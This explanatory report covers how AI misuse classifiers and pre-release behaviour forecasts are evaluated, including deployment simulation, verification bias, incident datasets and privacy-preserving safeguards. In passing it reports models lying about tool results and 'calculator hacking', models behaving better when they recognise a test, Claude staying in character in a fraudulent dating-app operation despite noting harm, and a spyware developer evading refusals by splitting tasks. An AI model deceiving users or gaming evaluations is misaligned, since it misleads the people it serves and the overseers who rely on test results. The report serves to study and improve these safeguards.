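Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which concern unacceptable content, such as hate or help with violent crime. Most of the others concern deception, such as lying about a tool's results.

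Because the same grader produces both rates, the results measure agreement between two sets of labels, as Anthropic's self-assessment scores did.

### Prompts chosen because an earlier model failed

OpenAI's usual test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real users' prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The company uses it for launch decisions, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

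Williams and colleagues could compare simulation with Challenging Prompts in nine categories across three releases. In 13 cases, the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%), little better than chance.

Simulation is probably better than Challenging Prompts, but the gap may be smaller than the difference between 92% and 54%. Those figures come from only thirteen cases, and three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the prompts about extremism, so the test predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven out of ten. Across all 27 changes, large and small, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

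Real prompts selected for difficulty can mislead researchers about live conversations. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to the Challenging Prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, but the rate in live conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

An invented example shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that ten of every 100,000 requests are of a kind that often defeated the old model:

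| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the 10 difficult requests | 5 | 2 |
| Harmful replies to the other 99,990 requests | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 32 |

A test made only of the difficult requests would show the failure rate falling from 50% to 20%, even though users received twice as many harmful replies. A developer who tests a new classifier only on attacks that the last version missed could be misled in the same way. That test shows whether the new version catches those attacks, but not whether it misses attacks that the last version caught.

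### Predicted and actual rates

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting whether it will rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared simulation with two simpler methods of predicting GPT-5.4's rates. One converted Challenging Prompts scores into live rates, using the results of three earlier models. The other assumed that every rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

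| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Challenging Prompts estimate | Simulation | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
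| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation gave closer estimates than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The Challenging Prompts estimate for non-violent crime was 16 times too low because GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to those prompts.

But simulation was no better overall than assuming unchanged rates. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much. An earlier version of the analysis had somewhat favoured simulation, partly because it gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues found and corrected the mistake after seeing the results.

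The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched. The actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate, whereas a prediction of no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations. The prompts then came from the right period and users, but the biggest errors remained, so the simulation's set-up caused most of the error. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed too much from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Real prompts are therefore not enough to make a test realistic. A classifier test could have a similar problem if it left out earlier messages that the classifier receives in use.

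The audit for new misbehaviour was more encouraging. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit was run on that model retrospectively, but it would have found the behaviour before release. This is only one example, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### What replayed conversations leave out

OpenAI says that its experiments can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The company therefore treats simulation as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement.

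Simulation is also poorly suited to adaptive attackers. It replays a message that someone wrote for the old model and stops after one reply. A person whose jailbreak failed against the new model might rewrite it and succeed, but the simulation would record only the refusal.

Even ordinary use changes quickly. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this, but Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations would probably give better predictions.

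Replayed conversations have an advantage over constructed tests because models seldom recognise them as tests. When asked to tell tests from live conversations, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests as a test, compared with 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a misleadingly good score. This might also affect language models used as classifiers, although the experiment didn't examine them.

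Coding agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the agents' tools, with access to the original files and records of past tool use. When a model tried to tell which of two sessions was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast made this way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's earlier model Sol.

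### Using WildChat instead of private conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, a set of public conversations from 2023 and 2024, could be used instead. They had three of the models write new final replies in 100,000 WildChat conversations.

The predictions were less accurate but still informative. They were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

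Outsiders also can't see the models' private reasoning, which the grader used to detect deception. Without it, the average error in the deception-related categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Old public conversations may therefore be good enough to find large differences between chat models, but they are less likely to reveal a small change. The study did not test them on models from other companies.

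### A mental-health chatbot in tests and in use

Live conversations can also show what a classifier misses. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Ash's safety classifier screens for users at risk of suicide or self-harm, not for attackers. Its task is still similar to a misuse classifier's, because it must find a few serious conversations among many ordinary ones, and people often express the risk indirectly.

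Ash has two safeguards. The classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. Separately, the chat model can offer a crisis line in its reply. The researchers counted a failure only when a user at risk received neither.

They first ran the chat model on four published tests, alongside six general-purpose models. Three of the tests measured whether replies were safe:

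| Test | Ash | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs | 6.2% | 17.2–52.0% |
| Same prompts, followed by "This is for a presentation" | 12.3% | 30.7–75.7% |
| Safe replies to plainly dangerous requests | 99.95% | 100% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks over several turns | 99.9% | About 99–100% |

Every model scored close to 100% on the last two tests, so those tests could no longer show which models were better. The first test was more informative, because on its prompts about suicide and self-harm, the claim about a presentation raised Ash's rate of harmful replies from 0.4% to 10%.

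The fourth test measured how directly models answer questions about suicide. Ash answered directly 11% of the time, less often than any other model tested. Stamatis and colleagues caution that this rate does not measure safety, because Ash also avoided harmless questions about national statistics.

All four tests used the chat model without the safety classifier, so they provide no laboratory score to compare with the classifier's performance in use.

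### What the safety classifier missed

The 20,000 conversations came from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Half were from September 2025 and half from December. A language model judge read each one four times, looking for signs of risk. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December |
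|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk that the classifier missed | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from either safeguard | 3 | 0 |

The September and December columns aren't directly comparable. In September, one flag in four readings was enough for a review, but this produced too much work, so in December the researchers required three.

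The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and the chat model offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three all involved self-harm rather than suicide. Real language can be very different from a constructed prompt. In one of the missed cases, a user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for urgency. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, but the chat model interpreted them correctly and offered help.

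These numbers don't give the classifier's true-positive rate, because the psychologists did not review the 456 conversations that both the classifier and the judge flagged. If all 456 involved real risk, the classifier caught 456 of 536 cases, or 85%. If only half did, it caught 228 of 308, or 74%. Both figures exclude conversations that the judge didn't flag.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38% for the whole system, which is three of the 800 conversations the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those 800. The same three failures are 3.8% of the 80 cases the classifier missed, and 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations. Readers need to know which total each failure rate refers to before comparing them.

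### How verification bias hides misses

Verification bias can inflate a true-positive rate even when some of the cases that a test passed also get a more reliable check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented cancer scan:

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
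| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with 40 of the 400 with normal scans. Scaling each group up to include the patients without biopsies gives 50 × 100/75 = 67 cancers with an abnormal scan and 5 × 400/40 = 50 with a normal one. The scan's true-positive rate is then 67 out of 117, or 57%.

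This correction assumes that the patients checked in each group resemble the rest of the group. It is also unreliable when the check finds few misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, the corrected rate would be 77%, compared with 87% for one cancer and 100% for none. Cronin and Vickers simulated 5,000 patients, a tenth of whom had the reliable check, and found that corrected AUCs typically ranged from 0.58 to 0.86, although the true value was 0.75.

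The problem is worse for misuse classifiers because attacks are so rare. The classifier in the earlier example catches 90 of 100 attacks among a million conversations, a true-positive rate of 90%, and passes about 990,000 conversations. If reviewers read a random 1,000 of those, they will probably find none of the ten missed attacks and estimate that the classifier catches everything. If they happen to find one, they will estimate 990 missed attacks and a true-positive rate of about 8%.

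### What a clean sample of 600 can show

The psychologists had seen only conversations that the judge, the classifier or both had flagged, so scaling up couldn't correct the main results for Ash. Stamatis and colleagues therefore drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without knowing what either had flagged. The clinicians found risk in six conversations, and the chat model had offered crisis resources in all six, so the sample contained no failures.

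A sample without failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n random conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the solution:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a sample contains no failures, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. For 600 conversations, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. If more than 0.5% of all conversations were failures, more than 95% of random samples of this size would contain at least one failure.

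The 0.5% bound is a share of all conversations, and only about 1% of the sample involved risk. At that rate, about 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations would involve risk, and the bound would allow up to 500 failures, or half of those cases. Applying the exact formula to the six cases gives a similar answer, since a system that failed 39% of users at risk would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right.

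Other evidence suggests Ash does much better than that. The judge also flagged all six cases, and its review of the full 20,000 conversations led to only three known failures. Allowing for cases the judge may have missed, Stamatis and colleagues estimate between three and about 5.5 failures. This estimate assumes the chat model handles the cases the judge misses as well as the others, but a message too indirect for the judge to flag might also be too indirect for the chat model to recognize.

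The result also applies to the two safeguards together, and the paper doesn't report how many of the six cases the classifier caught. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI. Users who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

A sample of 600 shows almost nothing about rarer events. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier misses no more than about 10% of attacks, reviewers would need to find 29 attacks and confirm that it caught them all. The table shows how many random conversations they would have to read, on average, to find that many.

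| Share of conversations that are attacks | Attacks expected in 600 conversations | Conversations needed to find 29 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 2,900 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 29,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 290,000 |

At the lowest rate, 100 attacks per million conversations, 94% of samples of 600 conversations would contain no attacks, so a classifier that never flagged anything would usually pass with no misses. For a sample with no misses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5%, or 5,000 missed attacks per million conversations, even though there would be only 100 attacks to miss.

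Williams and colleagues suggest reducing the reading by sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling. For a classifier, reviewers could read many of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and fewer of those that scored very low. But the missed attacks that Biswas studied often scored close to zero, so reviewers would still have to read many conversations that look harmless.

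## Documented incidents as test material

Serious misuse is rare, so a random sample of live conversations has to be very large to contain much of it. Incident reports avoid this problem because somebody has already found the case. A journalist, a user or the company that runs an AI system describes something that went wrong with it, and researchers can check whether a classifier would have caught it.

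### From an incident report to a test item

Turning a report into a test item takes four steps, and each loses something:

1. Researchers search news stories, social media and incident databases for reports. They can't find misuse that went unnoticed or that a company kept private.
2. They recover the conversation, often from screenshots or quotations. Earlier messages, files and the developer's instructions to the model may be missing, although a classifier in use could have read them.
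3. They label the harm. They know how the conversation ended, which a classifier reading the first message does not.
4. They run the classifier on the text. An attacker whose prompt was blocked might have reworded it, but the recorded text stays the same. The classifier's developers may also have trained it on a well-known incident.

For *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database, social media and major news sites. They kept only text conversations between a person and a language model where all or a large part of the exact wording was public. They also required credible evidence, such as screenshots consistent with the system or confirmation by a reliable news organisation. Finally, the failure had to be capable of causing at least slight reputational, legal or financial harm to the organisation running the system.

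Only 68 conversations qualified, fewer than one in ten of the incidents reviewed, and all but four are in English. For each one, the researchers made a safe version with the same user messages and new replies, which GPT-4o drafted and people edited. This brought the dataset to 136 examples. In one original, a user asks Meta's BlenderBot "Who is a terrorist?" and it names a Dutch politician. In the safe version, the reply defines the word "terrorist".

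### How classifiers scored on RealHarm

Le Jeune and colleagues tested ten moderation systems. For comparison, they gave three general-purpose language models a list of RealHarm's harm categories and asked them to judge each conversation.

| Classifier | Unsafe conversations caught (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
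| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
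| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The last column gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of the 68 safe conversations that a classifier flagged. The paper's "FPR" column instead gives the share of a classifier's flags that were wrong. For LLM Guard, the false-positive rate is 51%, while the paper lists 40%.

The researchers also scored the two halves of the dataset differently. Many of the classifiers could not read a whole conversation, so the researchers ran them on single messages. In the unsafe half, a flag on any message, including the user's, counted as a catch. In the safe half, only flags on the system's replies counted as false alarms. Under these rules, a classifier that flagged every user message and no replies would catch all 68 unsafe conversations with no false alarms.

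The general-purpose models did best, but they had the advantage of access to the entire conversation and to information about which kinds of harm the researchers had in mind. Their training data may also have included news stories about famous incidents. Differences in style could also have helped them tell safe replies from unsafe ones, since GPT-4o had drafted the safe replies and some of the unsafe ones came from much older chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay from 2016.

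With 68 conversations in each half, small differences mean little. Even a classifier that raises no false alarms in this test could have a true false-positive rate of about 4%. Le Jeune and colleagues say RealHarm should not serve as a quantitative benchmark.

### Attacks and failures with no attacker

Most of the incidents aren't misuse. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of them to flaws in the model, 9% to technical faults and 15% to intentional abuse. By type of harm, they classify 33% as false or invented information and 10% as disruption through methods such as prompt injection. The person who asked BlenderBot about terrorists did nothing wrong, so a misuse classifier that checks prompts should let the question through. A classifier that checks replies would have to detect that the accusation was false.

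If the 15% also applies to the 68 conversations in the dataset, about ten of them are attacks. A classifier that caught all ten and nothing else would score 15% on RealHarm. Another that missed every attack but caught 40 of the other 58 failures would score 59%. An operator worried about attackers should prefer the first classifier.

The paper gives no separate scores for the attacks, and ten attacks would be too few to measure a true-positive rate. OpenAI's classifier and Perspective scored low, so they would have prevented few of these embarrassing incidents, but this doesn't establish that they are bad at catching misuse.

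The attacks that did qualify are probably unusual. Someone who tricks a company's chatbot into swearing may post a screenshot for fun, and it becomes news because it embarrasses the company. Attacks that produce instructions for a crime are probably documented less often, because the people behind them have good reason to keep quiet.

### A fraud made up of ordinary conversations

A company investigating misuse of its own service can see far more than a screenshot shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and covert copying of Claude's abilities into other models. Anthropic describes the cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't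 typical misuse."

In one case, a China-based studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Users paid to continue their conversations. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, using more than 4,700 personas.

Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception and the way the studio made money were "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its replies.

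Scoring these messages one at a time would be misleading however researchers labelled them. If they labelled every message harmful because it was part of a fraud, a classifier that flagged none would score 0%, even though an honest companion app might send the same words. Training on those labels would teach the classifier to flag friendly conversation. If they labelled each message by its content, nearly all would be labelled harmless, and a classifier that flagged none would score almost perfectly while missing the fraud. A better test would treat the whole operation as one item and include honest companion apps as harmless items.

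Looking at many messages together can reveal a difference too small to see in any one of them. Suppose a classifier flags one in 10,000 messages from an honest companion app and two in 10,000 from the fraudulent network. A single flag is then very weak evidence of fraud. Over 2.36 million messages from each, the honest app would produce about 236 flags and the network about 472, a gap far too large to be chance if the errors are independent. If the messages were indistinguishable, collecting more would not help, and investigators would need outside information, such as how the studio advertised its apps.

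They would also need to know which accounts belong together. Anthropic's self-assessment system groups flags by organisation, but this studio used many throwaway organisations. A test that presents all the traffic as one customer's would make the operation look easier to detect than it was.

Other cases in the report pose the same difficulty. A buyer for Russian defence customers asked for price quotes, supplier searches and tender documents, and each request looked mundane. A developer of spyware aimed at Iranians made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A test using only the direct requests would have missed that weakness.

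Some operations are hard to label even with all the evidence. In two of the biological cases, researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Counting these cases as missed attacks would measure disagreement with Anthropic's policy rather than classifier error.

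### Errors in incident counts

Incident records can also help testers choose which attacks to emphasise, if the counts are reliable. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes an expert ranking of the ten most important risks to applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared this ranking with a large collection of incidents. Both belong to the group that produces the ranking, but their analysis is not an official OWASP publication.

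The 7,714 reports collected came mostly from databases of software vulnerabilities, with a few hundred from AIAAIC, a database of harms and controversies involving AI. Three language models sorted the reports into 20 risk categories, and 6,639 received a usable label. Because the models were classifying descriptions of incidents rather than prompts, their mistakes distort the counts.

Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that some applications search for relevant text. It was 31% for the exposure of a system's hidden instructions, partly because attackers often expose those instructions in order to write a better prompt injection, so one incident can fit both categories.

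A simple correction shows how much this matters:

estimated incidents = reports in the category × precision / true-positive rate

Suppose a classifier assigns 100 reports to each of two categories and finds half of the real incidents in both. If its precision is 93% in the first category and 13% in the second, the estimated totals are 186 and 26 real incidents. The first risk is then about seven times as common in the collection as the second, even though the raw counts are equal.

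Lambros and Wilson used a more complex statistical model to correct for both kinds of error, but they had to guess some inputs. For 16 of the 20 categories, they had no measured true-positive rate on the AIAAIC reports and assumed a value of roughly 1%. At that rate, each correctly labelled report represents about 100 incidents, so the assumption could affect the result more than the data do.

The correct labels are uncertain too. The project's author, who was the only reviewer, checked 1,200 reports and overruled the models' consensus on 553. About 38% of the reports checked belonged in none of the categories. The classification reproduced only 26% of the existing labels in a separate check on 46 incidents that another OWASP group had collected.

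The resulting ranking barely agrees with the experts'. Prompt injection ranked first among the experts but twelfth in the incident data, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Misinformation ranked thirteenth among the experts and second in the incident data. Overall agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.57. That interval includes zero, the value expected by chance.

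Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low because developers defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. Their sources probably also contribute, because a vulnerability database records flaws in software, and few of the more than 15,000 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found online would lead to an entry. If many successful prompt injections go unreported, a test built in proportion to the incident counts would include too few of them.

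### Who noticed the incident

A classifier's score on documented incidents depends on how those incidents were discovered. Anthropic began investigating one biological case after its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The same classifier would be certain to catch that request if researchers added it to a test. By contrast, Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and of a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya through one from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways the company finds such activity.

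An invented example shows how far the results can diverge. Suppose there are 100 operations, and a classifier catches 60 of them.

| Which operations enter the record | Caught | Missed | Apparent true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Those the classifier caught, plus four from outside tips | 60 | 4 | 94% |
| Ten that got through and made the news | 0 | 10 | 0% |

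The company's record has the same verification bias as other tests that rely on a classifier's own flags. News reports have the opposite bias, because attacks that a classifier stops are rarely reported. RealHarm is closer to the news reports, since every incident in it got past whatever safeguards the system had at the time. This makes it a hard test for any classifier similar to those safeguards.

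Publication adds another filter, because unusual cases make better reports than routine ones. Anthropic describes five biological cases and one network of dating apps, but these counts don't show how common biological misuse is relative to romance fraud. A larger Anthropic analysis depends less on a few striking stories because it covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But automated safeguards and staff investigations found all of these accounts, so the analysis can't show how many similar ones both missed.

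## Privacy limits on collecting and sharing real attacks

A company can investigate a suspicious account only if somebody has kept its conversations. Some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic kept nothing after answering a request. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring these customers to let it keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Many of them, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic then developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse in conversations that stay in the customer's own cloud storage. The public beta opened on 23 November 2026.

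### What Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reveals

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the 30-day rule by citing attacks that are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker resends a prompt with small changes, often hundreds of times, until one version gets through. If each version had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A classifier that reads each request separately could block nearly all of them without detecting that they are part of the same attack. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

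The new system scans a rolling window of a customer's traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that exceed their users' instructions. When it finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or replies. The customer's security team then looks up the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers.

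On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also lists customer-owned storage, customer-managed encryption keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a customer can choose one without the others.

With all three in place, what Anthropic learns about real attacks depends largely on the customers' reports. If customers report honestly, Anthropic could estimate the system's precision but not its true-positive rate, because the security teams review only flagged conversations, another case of verification bias. A customer may also be reluctant to report its own employees. If the organisation itself is the attacker, as the dating-app studio was, the flags go to the people responsible. Anthropic offers the system only to eligible organisations, which should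 make this less likely.

An outside evaluator would learn even less. They couldn't check a Safety Case without the conversations behind it, which belong to the customer. They also couldn't draw a random sample of all the traffic without every customer's permission. If someone used credentials stolen from several companies, each company would hold only part of the evidence.

Customers could share counts instead of conversations. Suppose 100 customers each read 300 random conversations that the system passed, and none finds any misuse. By the rule of three, each customer could still have misses in up to 1% of its passed conversations. Pooling all 30,000 conversations lowers the limit on the average rate across customers to 0.01%. At that limit, there would still be 100 missed attacks per million conversations, as many as the service in the earlier examples received in total. The evaluator would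 also have to trust the customers to choose conversations at random and judge them consistently.

### OpenAI's system for the same customers

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an alert that gives the company only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. OpenAI can use the alert to decide whether to act against an account, but its staff can't read the conversations.

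| Arrangement | Where the conversations stay | Who can read flagged ones | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | A small group of approved reviewers | The conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's staff | The customer's report |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's with the customer's encryption keys | The customer's staff | Category and severity |

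OpenAI's customers can choose to share conversations when they appeal or help with an investigation. These conversations would be a poor sample for measuring precision, because wrongly accused customers have more reason to share. Suppose half of 100 alerts are correct. If customers share 40 of the 50 false alarms but five of the 50 real cases, about 11% of the alerts OpenAI can check will be correct.

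The system is also designed only for eligible business and API customers, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes. OpenAI treats consumer ChatGPT users differently and uses some of their conversations for testing.

### How leaving out customers changes a miss rate

For most of their work on deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding tool Codex. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before the researchers used the remaining conversations, and the paper reports only aggregate results. The researchers say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic.

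The exclusions protect people who have refused permission and businesses with confidential material, but attackers may prefer the excluded channels. A person planning a fraud can turn off data sharing or open a Temporary Chat, and the API makes it easy to automate thousands of requests. In the child-abuse case that self-assessment uncovered at Anthropic, the customer used the API. The OpenAI sample also leaves out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons, and an attacker could hide a prompt injection in such a file.

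Excluding a channel biases the miss rate if attacks there are harder or easier to catch:

true miss rate = w × m₁ + (1 − w) × m₂

Here w is the share of attacks in the included channels, m₁ is the miss rate there, and m₂ is the miss rate in the excluded channels. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks in ordinary chats but 30% in the excluded channels, where attackers split their work into smaller requests.

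| Share of attacks in excluded channels | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 17.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 25% |

The measured miss rate stays at 5% no matter how many attackers move to the excluded channels. If an evaluator knew that 80% of attacks used those channels but not how the classifier handled them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

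Even if the classifier worked equally well on included and excluded conversations, the exclusions could distort the base rate. Suppose that 600,000 of a service's million conversations are eligible for testing, but only 20 of its 100 attacks are among them. The sample would contain about 33 attacks per million conversations, a third of the real rate. An operator who relied on that figure could underestimate the classifier's precision and the number of attacks it misses.

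### Grouped summaries in Clio

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in a December 2024 paper, lets analysts study private conversations without seeing them. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Clio groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and has Claude describe the rest. Claude checks the descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

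Grouping similar conversations can reveal errors in a misuse classifier. Anthropic found that its classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when users asked for a translation, and wrongly flagged some conversations about job applications and role-playing games. Analysts can look for misses in groups with few flags, which they can't do by reviewing only flagged conversations.

The minimum group size protects individuals but can hide rare attacks. If a group needed 50 accounts, a new jailbreak used by ten people would either disappear or end up in a larger group whose description might not mention it. Clio's accuracy is also hard to judge from the summaries. In a test on about 20,000 synthetic chats, it recovered the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, but an error on one rare attack would barely affect that score. The descriptions also leave out the exact wording that researchers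 need to rerun an attack on another classifier.

### Validating a classifier without reading live conversations

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim et al., 2026) proposes validating classifiers on synthetic conversations and existing collections of real ones, so that nobody has to routinely read live traffic. Its classifiers flag signs of psychological risk in a chatbot's replies, such as claims to have emotions or encouragement to replace human relationships. They don't detect misuse, but the results show what can happen when a classifier trained on synthetic text is applied to real conversations.

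The Microsoft researchers generated 47,062 replies with language models. They compared a simple linear classifier with a "cascade", in which a language model checks whatever the linear classifier flags. The table gives the precision of each.

| Test data | Linear classifier | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic replies held out from training | 76% | 86% |
| Real conversations with the companion app Replika | 38% | 76% |
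| Real conversations with signs of delusion | 66% | 97% |

The synthetic test alone would have made the linear classifier look twice as precise as it was on Replika. However, the rows aren't directly comparable, because the Replika figures cover six kinds of risk instead of eight. The Replika figures are also uncertain because they rest on a sample of 100 flags. Precision also depends on how common risky replies are, and the last collection had many of them, so the drop in precision on Replika may be partly a base-rate effect.

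The true-positive rate on the real conversations remains unknown because the researchers read only flagged replies. On 10,066 replies from WildChat, the linear classifier flagged at least one risk in 3.2%, while a language model alone flagged 0.4%. Either the classifier raised many false alarms or the language model missed many cases, and we can't tell which from flag rates alone.

Akpinar and colleagues also warn that a classifier's probabilities may not carry over to live traffic. Even if only the base rate changes, the correction can be enormous:

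live odds = test odds × (live base-rate odds / test base-rate odds)

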